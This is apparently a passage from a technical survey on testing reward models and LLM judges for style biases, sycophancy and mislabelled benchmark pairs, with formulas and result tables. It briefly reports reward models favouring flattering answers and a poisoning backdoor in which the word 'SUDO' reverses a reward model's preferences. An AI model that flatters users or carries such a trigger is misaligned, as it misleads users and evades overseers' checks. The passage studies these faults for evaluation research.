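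Rewriting twice can't correct a side effect that occurs in only one direction. In one of the sentiment examples, GPT-4o made a description of a criminal justice degree more negative by changing "able to" to "unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE attributes the difference of about 0.07 to tone, the largest effect among the ten examples printed for that dataset, even though the negative version is also false. A few attributes don't apply to some responses. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, GPT-4o produced "annoyingly the same size". The main protection against such cases is to read a sample of the rewrites.

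### Asking people which version is better

RATE estimates how much an attribute changes the reward, but not whether it should. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used human judgements to establish whether an attribute should raise or lower the reward. It studied five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

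For each attribute, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to increase the attribute, and rewrote that version to reduce it. The two rewrites form the test pair, as in RATE. Three people compared the responses in each pair, and the majority decided which was better. Paid raters judged the pairs for four of the attributes. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because many of those questions required knowledge of language research.

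Let $y'_i$ be the version with more of the attribute, $y_i$ the version with less, and $h_i$ equal to 1 if most people preferred $y'_i$ and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[R(x_i,y'_i) > R(x_i,y_i)\big]$$

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\,\mathbb{1}\big[R(x_i,y'_i) > R(x_i,y_i)\big] - h_i\,\Big|$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the version with more of the attribute. It should match the human share, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. If the two favour the flattering answer in opposite halves of the pairs, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

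Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork's 2024 preference data, and reported an average miscalibration of 39.4%. The results differed widely between attributes:

- **Length:** the reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%.
- **Jargon:** the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, and miscalibration was above 50%. If the reward models' choices had been unrelated to people's, those two shares would produce disagreement in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices carried almost no information about what people preferred.
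- **Vagueness:** the reward models favoured the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, and miscalibration was again above 50%.
- **Structure:** the reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but so did people, and miscalibration was only 12.6%.
- **Sycophancy:** the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. They still disagreed with people in 40.6% of pairs.

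The skew of nearly 90% towards structured answers does not show a severe bias without a human baseline, because people who read these answers also liked lists. By contrast, LLM judges favoured sycophantic answers in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from Skywork's data, when only one response was structured as a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the test pairs, the attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues infer that reward models can turn a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference. They then retrained the reward models on rewritten pairs.

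The human labels are less solid for some attributes than for others. The paper gives an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, and from this we can work out how often all three raters agreed:

| Attribute | Agreement rate | Unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | 57% |
| Structure | 80.7% | 42% |
| Jargon | 77.3% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | 22% |
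| Length | 71.9% | 16% |

Three people choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time. Raters could also declare a tie, which complicates the comparison, but their votes on length and sycophancy clearly contain a lot of noise. Even a perfect reward model would be substantially miscalibrated against such labels. The figures for vagueness and jargon are more reliable in this respect.

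The rewrites also changed more than one attribute at a time. In the length example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, so it is also more informative and more technical. In the vagueness example, the vague answer is divided into labelled topics, while the specific answer is in prose. A reward model could therefore score the vague answer higher because of its structure rather than its vagueness. The paper also prints the instruction for removing sycophancy where the instruction for removing structure should be. This may be only a printing error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, both versions could have kept their structure.

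### JudgeBiasBench

Many attributes besides those five could mislead a reward model. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used human preference data to build JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 types of bias. For seven of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses in a pair, weakening the feature in the chosen response and adding it to the rejected one. The seven features are length, citations of authority, attractive formatting ("beauty"), assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone, and concrete details such as numbers.

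The other five types leave most of the text unchanged. The gender and race types each put a sentence such as "I am a woman" before the chosen response. The remaining three apply only to judges that see both responses at once. One adds a claim that most people prefer the rejected response, one inserts a phrase between the responses that suggests second thoughts, and one swaps the order of the responses.

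A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the altered responses in the rewritten and identity pairs. Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs where its choice still matched the original human preference. Two PhD students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that 95 had the intended feature and 97 preserved the original order of quality.

The benchmark's main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate:

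$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the change}}$$

It leaves out pairs that the model got wrong from the start, in order to separate bias from simple inability to recognise the better response. These are the rates for two reward models and two LLM judges:

| Bias | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini |
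|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12.5% | 38.2% | 11.2% | 30.5% |
| Authority | 3.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Beauty | 22.2% | 35.2% | 22.1% | 13.7% |
| Assertiveness | 7.0% | 20.7% | 5.9% | 10.3% |
| Sycophancy | 10.5% | 19.8% | 8.1% | 14.8% |
| Sentiment | 6.5% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| Concreteness | 7.8% | 18.9% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Gender | 19.0% | 32.5% | 10.3% | 18.9% |
| Race | 18.0% | 39.3% | 12.7% | 25.5% |
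| Claimed majority | – | – | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Second thoughts | – | – | 11.9% | 8.5% |
| Position | – | – | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| **Overall** | **11.4%** | **23.3%** | **10.2%** | **12.3%** |
| Accuracy on unaltered pairs | 80.3% | 83.1% | 83.9% | 83.8% |

The Llama reward model was more accurate than Skywork's on unaltered pairs but twice as sensitive to the added features, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The overall rates for reward models and LLM judges cover different sets of biases, but on the nine types they share, Claude averaged 8.5% and Skywork 11.4%. Both LLM judges have since been replaced by newer models. Small judges trained specifically for evaluation did much worse, with an overall rate of 42.4% for Prometheus-7B.

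The Bias Sensitivity Rate counts changes in only one direction. Zhou and colleagues also report how many wrong verdicts became right, and the average margin before and after the change. The fall in accuracy follows from these counts over 3,004 pairs:

| Reward model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall in accuracy | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 270 | 200 | 2.3 points | 4.36 → 4.01 |
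| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 243 | 1.5 points | 9.15 → 8.54 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 499 | 230 | 9.0 points | 8.23 → 5.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 588 | 161 | 14.2 points | 1.44 → 0.92 |

For the two newer Skywork models, about as many pairs change order in one direction as in the other. A rate of 11.4% therefore does not mean that the added features misled the reward model in 11.4% of cases. Any rewrite moves the scores a little, so pairs with small margins will change order in both directions. Filtering with Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have made some altered pairs easier, because it kept those in which the chosen response was still recognisably better.

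The other two models lose far too much accuracy for this explanation to hold. The margins follow the same pattern, shrinking by 7% to 8% for the newer Skywork models, 30% for the 2024 model and 36% for the Llama model. A control set of rewrites that leave the feature unchanged would show how much of each model's rate comes from rewriting alone. JudgeBiasBench compares originals with single rewrites, the comparison that RATE was designed to avoid.

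The gender and race results need particular care because the benchmark compares a response that begins with a statement of identity with one without it. An answer to a programming question is slightly worse if it opens with "I am a woman", because the sentence is irrelevant, and a reward model could lower the score for that reason alone. Comparing responses whose opening sentences differ only in the identity stated would separate discrimination from a penalty for irrelevant openings.

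### Finding attributes to test

All three studies started from a list of attributes the researchers already suspected. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model propose and refine candidates. They found that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, sometimes favoured made-up content and redundant spacing, an attribute researchers would be unlikely to list in advance.

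A plausible explanation for a reward model's preference is often wrong, so it needs testing. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses and suggest which feature of the higher-scoring one the reward model had rewarded. They then added that feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model FsfairX, adding the feature raised the reward in 46% of cases and removing it lowered the reward in 44%, but only 36% of the suggestions passed both tests. When the suggestions came from a small model trained on the results of such tests, 48% passed both.

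Requiring the reward to rise when an attribute is added and fall when it is removed gives some protection against side effects of rewriting, even with a single rewrite in each direction. If rewriting improves the prose, it raises the reward in both cases, so an attribute with no effect would pass the first check and tend to fail the second. However, an attribute with a real but small effect may fail too.

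### Attributes with no fixed direction

Length is the hardest of these attributes to judge, because some questions need a long answer and others a short one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. A reward model whose scores did not depend on length would therefore be wrong on some prompts.

An average effect can hide this completely. Suppose half the prompts ask for detail and half for brevity, and three reward models react to a longer response as follows:

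| Reward model | Effect when the user wants detail | Effect when the user wants brevity | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the request | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores length | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the opposite | −1 | +1 | 0 |

All three have an average treatment effect of zero, but only the first is right. The tester has to estimate the effect separately for each kind of prompt, or get a human judgement for each pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

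*DynaCF* neutralises surface features of the chosen response, including verbosity, and records the absolute change in the margin and whether the rejected response now wins. It treats a change in either direction as a sign of reliance on shortcuts. This is reasonable for decorative formatting, but less so for length when the prompt calls for detail.

Another solution is to set a weaker requirement for which the correct order is known. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, allow a reward model to favour long or short answers, provided that length alone doesn't make it prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. They compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems (184 words on average) with correct solutions of similar length, and with wordier versions of those correct solutions (477 words on average). The reward model should choose the correct solution equally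 often in both comparisons.

None of the five reward models tested met this standard. An older one, based on the language model DeBERTa, was at chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct solution when it was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data selected to remove the preference for long responses, which seems to have overcorrected it. However, only the wordy solutions had been rewritten, so some of the difference could come from other changes made in rewriting.

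Expressions of doubt have a direction that depends on whether the answer is correct. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and proposed this order for a reward model that is able to do the task:

$$R(\text{correct}) \ge R(\text{correct, unsure}) \ge R(\text{wrong, unsure}) \ge R(\text{wrong})$$

Expressing doubt should never raise a correct answer's score or lower a wrong answer's score. In a dataset with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the average effect could be zero even for a reward model that scores doubt correctly, so the tester must measure the two groups separately. All five reward models preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hesitant one.

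## When the expected direction is really known

In a directional expectation test, a failure counts against the reward model only if the tester is right about which response should win. Often nobody has compared the two responses, and the tester relies on a label by construction, which is inferred from how the pair was made. For example, if an error was added to one copy of a response, the tester assumes that copy is worse. This label can be wrong even when every step seems to have worked as intended.

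### Three conditions for a valid pair

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, describe a system in which an AI agent writes tests for LLM judges. The agent reads a description of what a judge should measure and writes recipes, each consisting of an edit and its expected effect on the score. A test pair made from a recipe is valid only if three conditions hold:

- The recipe fits what the judge should measure ($A$).
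- The edited text contains the intended change ($Z$).
- The expected effect applies to this particular pair ($I$).

Each variable is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a pair is valid when $J = A \times Z \times I = 1$. The probability that a generated pair is valid is then

$$\Pr(J) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z)$$

The expected direction depends on both the recipe and what the judge measures. If a recipe adds relevant detail to a summary, a judge that measures concision should score the new version lower, but a judge that measures coverage should score it higher if the detail supplies important information that was missing. The two texts are the same in both cases, so the tester can't tell which direction to expect just by reading them.

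In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched several benchmarks for wrong labels and found examples of the other two failures in RM-Bench. One prompt is a request for the Timsort sorting algorithm in the programming language Lean 4. In one of its pairs, both responses are single sentences that differ only in how they merge the sorted parts. The chosen response uses "a merge sort-like approach" and the rejected one uses "a divide-and-conquer approach". Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so the rejected response has no error left.

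Another prompt asks for a Java program that checks whether a number is a power of three. The rejected response has a complete, correct program, but its explanation gives 1,162,261,467 as $3^{20}$ when it is $3^{19}$. The chosen response describes the method in one sentence and contains no code. The rejected response is still the better answer to the request, despite its error.

Ludwick and Hsiao measured how often each condition held for judges of five qualities: faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. They compared SANE with the *Judge Reliability Harness* (JRH; Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which tests every judge with a fixed set of recipes, such as reformatting or lengthening a text.

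| | SANE | JRH |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate recipes, counted once per judge | 133 | 35 |
| Recipe fits the judge | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Text contains the intended change, if the recipe fits | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| Expected effect applies, if both other conditions hold | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Valid pairs | 56.8% | 60.6% |

About 40% of the pairs from each system were therefore invalid. JRH's standard edits were easier to carry out but fitted fewer judges. When the other two conditions held, the expected effect nearly always applied, probably because most of these edits change only one thing. RM-Bench's Hard pairs combine an error with a large difference in length and formatting, so this condition is much harder for them to meet.

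These rates come from a majority vote of three GPT-5.2 verdicts, and Ludwick and Hsiao had no human labels to estimate how often the votes were wrong. The rates also depend on the kind of edit. Human reviewers accepted every edit unchanged in JRH's tests for three benchmarks of single responses. But they had to correct 14 of the 16 records of AI agents at work that GPT-4o had rewritten to fail their grading criteria. Dev and colleagues mainly blame GPT-4o's safety restrictions.

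A valid pair may also be too easy to separate good judges from bad ones. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges by how many faithfulness tests they passed, once with SANE's tests and once with JRH's, and compared each ranking with one based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.85 for SANE and only 0.10 for JRH, because both good and bad judges had high pass rates on JRH's tests.

### Finding wrong labels from the verdicts of 114 models

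Land and Bikel's audit checks labels without requiring anyone to know how the pairs were made. They collected the verdicts of 114 models, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker models do, and with a wrong label less often.

To make this precise, they used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions from the same set of answers. The probability that model $m$ agrees with the label of item $i$ is

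$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. Very weak models agree with the label at rate $c_i$ and very strong ones at rate $d_i$. The audit had four steps:

1. Land and Bikel removed 137 items with a tied or invalid most common answer, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer.
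2. They estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which generally better models also did better.
3. With the abilities fixed, they fitted two curves to each of the remaining 19,164 items. One has $d_i = 1$, so agreement rises towards 100% with ability. The other has $d_i = 0$, so it falls towards zero.
4. They compared how well the two curves fit, using the average log-likelihood $\ell_i$ of the observed verdicts:

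$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

A positive indicator means the falling curve fits better, which suggests the label is wrong. For example, suppose weaker models agree with a label 50% of the time and an equal number of stronger models agree 10% of the time. The best-fitting rising curve is nearly flat at 30%, with an average log-likelihood of about −0.61. A falling curve can match both rates, with an average of about −0.51, so the indicator is about 0.10.

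The indicator was positive for 874 items. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read each item with arguments from models on both sides and classify the label as correct, wrong or subjective. It classified 95% of the top 200 as mislabelled, not counting subjective items. Of all 874, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Ranking items only by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label gave 91.5% in the top 200, so most of the information comes from strong models disagreeing with the label.

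The 95% therefore measures agreement with a language model, not with human experts. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, although removing it barely changed the ranking. A mistake or preference that strong models share would still look like a wrong label. The audit flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions that Land and Bikel treated as correctly labelled. On those six, the stronger models seem to have chosen the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel so treat a high value as a reason to review an item, not to reverse its label.

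The number of label errors found also depends on which language model checks the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of suspicious pairs in the test portion of the HH-RLHF preference data. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors, but at least two of the three models agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on 38.

### Flagged labels in RM-Bench

RM-Bench accounts for 596 of the 874 flagged items. An item here is a single comparison between two versions of a response. The table shows how many the audit flagged at each difficulty level, with their share of the items that went into the fit:

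| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 43 (15%) | 44 (13%) | 112 (32%) |
| Code | 63 (10%) | 64 (12%) | 69 (12%) |
| Math | 23 (2%) | 18 (1%) | 35 (3%) |
| Safety | 41 (6%) | 38 (5%) | 46 (5%) |

Hard chat stands out because GPT-4o made its short responses by summarising long ones. For many requests, a summary of the answer no longer does what the user asked. In one example, the user asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response only restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected one contains working code. Other chosen responses reduce a recipe or a podcast script to a one-sentence description. A detailed answer with a small flaw can easily be better overall than responses like these.

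Land and Bikel read every item with an indicator above 0.05, including 374 from RM-Bench. Besides the over-shortened responses, they found pairs in which the injected error had disappeared or never existed, and errors in the original labels that carried over to every style version. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons from each original pair, so one wrong label can affect all nine.

But the 32% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate, because the audit judged the responses by a different criterion. Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to test whether a reward model rejects factual errors regardless of style. Land and Bikel asked models to choose the best response, and listed "level of detail" among the qualities to prioritise. A correct one-sentence answer should beat a detailed answer with a factual error by RM-Bench's criterion, but often not by the audit's. Land and Bikel also told the models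 to ignore length, but if strong models share a preference for detailed answers, that would also raise the number of flagged items.

At least one flagged item is mislabeled by either criterion. In this code pair, the program should return the counts of even and odd palindromes. The chosen JavaScript program ends with `return (evenCount, oddCount)`, which returns only the second number, while the rejected program returns both.

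### The reward model that agreed with suspect labels

On preference benchmarks, most of the reward models in the audit treated the flagged items much as other models did. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, which agreed with the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The reward models did not show this higher agreement on factual multiple-choice questions.

Land and Bikel leave two explanations open:

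- Accidental contamination: the training data may have included benchmark items or closely related pairs. In their paper on the model, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a different team from RM-Bench's, say that they drew on more than 40 public sources of preference data.
- Over-optimisation for particular benchmarks: public benchmarks can influence how developers generate synthetic training pairs and which version of a model they release, even if no benchmark item enters the training data.

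The model's verdicts can't distinguish between these, and Land and Bikel had no access to the training data. In the Skywork paper, the Llama 3.1 8B model scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, while a Qwen3 8B model trained on the same data scored 70.1%. Contaminated data could have affected both models, so contamination alone would explain the gap only if the Llama model memorised more. The Llama model may also have been better.

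Land and Bikel acknowledge that a model may share a benchmark's labelling rule for innocent reasons. A reward model that weighted factual accuracy well above detail would agree with many of the flagged labels in Hard chat, and would be right by RM-Bench's own criterion. But that weighting would give it no reason to prefer the faulty JavaScript program. Until someone checks the training data, the model's high RM-Bench score is weaker evidence of resistance to style bias than it appears.

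### How much wrong labels can change a score

The effect of label errors on a score depends on how often the reward model agrees with the wrong labels. Let $m$ be the measured accuracy, $e$ the share of wrong labels, and $q$ the rate at which the reward model agrees with them. Its accuracy on the correctly labelled items, $p$, is then

$$p = \frac{m - e\,q}{1 - e}$$

The 2024 Skywork model had a Hard accuracy of 46.6%. Suppose that 10% of the labels were wrong, a hypothetical figure rather than an estimate for RM-Bench.

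| Agreement with the wrong labels | $q$ | Accuracy on valid items |
|---|---|---|
| Never agrees | 0% | 51.8% |
| Agrees as often as the other reward models in the audit | 38% | 47.6% |
| Errors independent of the model's verdicts | 54% | 45.8% |
| Agrees as often as Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 78% | 43.1% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 40.7% |

In the first row, all the model's successes are on the valid 90% of items, so its accuracy on them is 46.6 / 90. In the third row, the model picks the truly better response with the same probability $p$ whether the label is right or wrong. It therefore agrees with a wrong label with probability $1-p$, which gives $0.466 = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$. Label errors of this kind pull every score towards 50%, so correcting for them lowers a score that is already below 50%.

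A good model should reject wrong labels more often than right ones, so label errors are probably more common among the pairs it appears to fail than in the test set as a whole. There is similar evidence from image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark that selects for images models get wrong. For the top five models, between 31% and 37% of errors were on images that both AI judges considered mislabelled. Accepting the corrected labels alongside the originals raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%.

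Even so, wrong labels can't account for all of the style bias in RM-Bench's chat domain. The 2024 Skywork model scored 33.9% there on Hard comparisons and 80.0% on Normal ones. If every label that the audit flagged in Hard chat were wrong, and the model had disagreed with all of them, its accuracy on the rest would be 33.9 / 68, or about 50%. Its Normal accuracy would be at least 77%, even if it had agreed with every wrong label in that group. The gap would still be at least about 27 points, down from 46. These estimates are approximate because Land and Bikel left some items out of the fit.

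Wrong labels also lower the score a perfect judge would get. If all the flagged labels were wrong, a judge that always chose the better response would score about 87% on Hard, averaged equally over the four domains. An experimental version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model, trained on still more pairs, scored 93.5%. Either many of the flagged labels are right, or the model got part of its score by agreeing with wrong ones.

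### Making the labels more reliable

Human checks help most when people see the final pair and decide which response is better, as Doddapaneni and colleagues' student reviewers did. Liu and colleagues' annotators checked only the facts in RM-Bench's chat pairs and, judging by the order of steps in the paper, did so before GPT-4o wrote the shorter versions. A check at that stage could not catch a shortened response that left out the error or the useful part of the answer.

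A program can check code by running unit tests, and math by comparing the final answer with a known one. This takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone's taste. It seems to have worked well for RM-Bench's math pairs, of which the audit flagged only 1% to 3%. But the audit flagged 10% to 12% of the code pairs, which also had automatic checks. Some of these were mislabeled because the tests missed a bug, and others differed only in presentation, including one pair whose two Rust functions were identical.

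An answer key can be wrong too. In one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The key gives 150, but the correct answer is 240. Any program that compares responses with that key will reward the wrong answer.

Dropping ambiguous pairs is sensible when the two responses are equivalent, as with the identical Rust functions, or when the choice is a matter of taste. But it is risky to use disagreement among models to decide which pairs to drop. If most strong models share a bias towards detailed answers, this removes the pairs that would have exposed the bias and makes every model look better on the remaining test. It is safer to have people review the pairs that models disagree on, and to report results with and without the pairs the reviewers reject.

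The tester also needs to state what "better" means. The Java pair is labeled correctly if the criterion is "the response without factual errors should win, however short it is", but incorrectly if it is "the more useful response should win". A tester can put the criterion in an LLM judge's prompt, but most reward models return a single score and take no such instruction. For these models, the most dependable pairs have the same order under either criterion, such as two complete programs of similar length, only one of which works.

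## What a failed test shows about a reward model

Even with a correct label, a failed test leaves the cause of the failure open. Suppose a reward model scores a long wrong answer above a short correct one. The natural conclusion is that it undervalues correctness, but that follows only if five premises hold:

| Premise | Another explanation if the premise is false |
|---|---|
| The label is right | The reward model preferred the better response |
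| Only the intended feature changed | The reward model reacted to something else in the text |
| The result is not noise | A different wording, set of items or training run would have given the opposite result |
| The reward model can detect the difference | It didn't recognise the error, so it had nothing to weigh against length |
| The pairs resemble those met in use | The fault is real but rarely affects a decision that matters |

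These explanations call for different remedies. Rebalancing the preference data may help a reward model that gives too little weight to errors it can detect. A model that can't follow the mathematics may need a stronger base model.

### Unintended changes and unusual pairs

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether edits that keep the meaning of both responses can reverse a reward model's preference. In one of its three methods, a program finds the words each score is most sensitive to. GPT-4o then rewords those parts of the response, and the process repeats until the reward model prefers the other response.

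In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The better response observes that the user seems to drink to calm down and suggests deep breathing instead, while the other response welcomes the user's enjoyment of alcohol. After rewording, the better response begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". It gives the same advice and is probably still the better of the two, but its new opening is much breezier, which is a fault in a reply to someone who may have a drinking problem. This change in tone may have affected the reward model's score.

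Another method adds a sentence to the correct answer warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the wrong answer saying that it is helpful and safe. Preferring the wrong answer is still a mistake, but a reader who couldn't check the facts would have some reason to make it too.

The last method uses a backdoor, created by training the reward model on poisoned data so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences. The backdoor is a serious fault, but the reversal is not evidence of how the reward model weighs accuracy when the word is absent.

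These pairs would rarely arise by chance. RM-Bench's Hard pairs are more natural, but they may not be typical either. A policy's responses to the same prompt tend to have a similar length and layout, so most comparisons between them are probably closer to the Normal ones.

### How much of a result is noise?

A single small margin is weak evidence because a harmless change of wording might reverse it. The tester can check this by rewording both responses in several ways and seeing how much the margin varies.

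Accuracy over a set of pairs also depends on which items happen to be in the set. If a reward model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Liu and colleagues list 129 chat items in RM-Bench, so the standard error for one of the nine chat comparisons is about 4.4 points when accuracy is near 50%. A score of 42% would then be within two standard errors of guessing. Their chat scores imply 183 items, which would lower the standard error to 3.7 points. Hard accuracy averages three comparisons, but these share the same prompts and errors, so the average is noisier than it would be with three separate sets of items. Even so, the 2024 Skywork model's 33.9% on Hard chat is too far below 50% to be plausibly due to chance.

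Scores also vary between training runs. In work on patterning, Wang and colleagues trained the same Gemma 2 9B reward model five times on the same data. Its overall Hard accuracy averaged 42.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. On safety prompts that a model should answer, the standard deviation was 4.0 points. One trained model's score is evidence about that model, but a claim about its training data or method needs results from several training runs.

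### Three patterns of failure

It is hard to tell from a single failure whether the reward model can detect the difference. RM-Bench's three accuracies give more information, because different faults produce different patterns:

- **Blind:** the reward model can't tell the correct response from the incorrect one. Its Normal accuracy is near 50%, whatever happens when the styles differ.
- **Overridden:** the reward model can tell them apart when their styles match, but a preference for elaborate responses outweighs the difference. Its Normal accuracy is good and its Hard accuracy is poor.
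- **Opposite style preference:** the reward model favours shorter or plainer responses. It does best on Hard, where the incorrect response is the more elaborate one.

The next table gives examples. Two of them are reward models that Sun and colleagues altered by subtracting the average difference between their activations for Markdown and for plain text.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Pattern |
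|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, altered | 46.8% | 46.4% | 49.6% | Blind |
| Gemma 2 9B on code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% | Apparently blind, with a preference for elaborate responses |
| Gemma 2 9B on chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% | Overridden |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | Opposite style preference |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, altered | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | Almost blind, with a strong opposite style preference |

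The two Gemma rows come from the same reward model, so its fault depends on the domain. Its Hard accuracy is almost the same in chat and code, but the evidence that it could recognise the better response is good only in chat.

Normal accuracy near 50% on RM-Bench's code pairs doesn't prove that a reward model can't detect bugs. Each pair contains two separate programs, which can differ in structure, comments and variable names as well as correctness. The reward model could detect a bug and still score the buggy program higher because of one of these other differences. Two programs that are identical except for an injected bug would be a better test.

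A reward model can score high on Hard without being robust. SOLAR's Hard accuracy was almost 23 points above the 2024 Skywork model's, but its accuracy was 10 points lower on Easy than on Normal. A robust reward model would do equally well on both.

The standard error of these overall scores is at most about 1.6 points, so chance could explain why SOLAR did slightly better on Hard than on Normal, but not plausibly the 12-point gap between Easy and Hard. SOLAR's average accuracy was close to chance in math (52.3%) and code (49.6%), so its overall Hard score isn't evidence that it could recognise errors in those domains.

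### Reward models trained on random labels

A reward model that can't tell which response is better may still give scores that vary systematically with something else, such as length. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs. When half were swapped, the labels carried no information about which response people preferred, and the accuracy of a reward model based on DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, fell to chance. Yet the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39.

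The correlation of 0.39 between length and score is only moderate, although Wu describes the resulting scores as ordered by length. If lengths and scores are roughly normally distributed, the longer of two random responses would get the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 55% at a correlation of 0.16. The training labels were random, so the tendency presumably comes from the pretrained language model or from chance patterns in the training sample.

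A reward model like this has learned nothing useful about correctness. It would fail many tests in which the wrong answer is longer, but it would be wrong to conclude from those failures that it had learned to reward length over correctness.

Milder corruption barely affects pairwise accuracy. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the DeBERTa model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, although its ranking changed for 11% of the pairs. If both figures refer to the same pairs, about 6% of the rankings went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some rankings might have changed in another training run even without the swapped labels.

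The average margin was more sensitive than accuracy. For DeBERTa, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger Gemma 2 2B, when about 33% were wrong. Margins are therefore worth recording alongside accuracy, but they can be compared only between reward models that score on the same scale.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins eliminated nearly everything the reward models had learned, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. A reward model may therefore also fail on subtle test pairs because similar pairs in its training data had labels too unreliable to learn from.

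### Reweighting the training pairs

Changing a reward model and testing it again gives stronger evidence about the cause of a failure. If making the model less sensitive to style raises Hard accuracy without changing Normal accuracy, style was probably overriding an ability the model already had.

Wang and colleagues tried this with patterning, their method of reweighting the training pairs, which takes four steps:

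1. Train a reward model as usual, then sample many slightly altered versions of its weights that still fit the training data.
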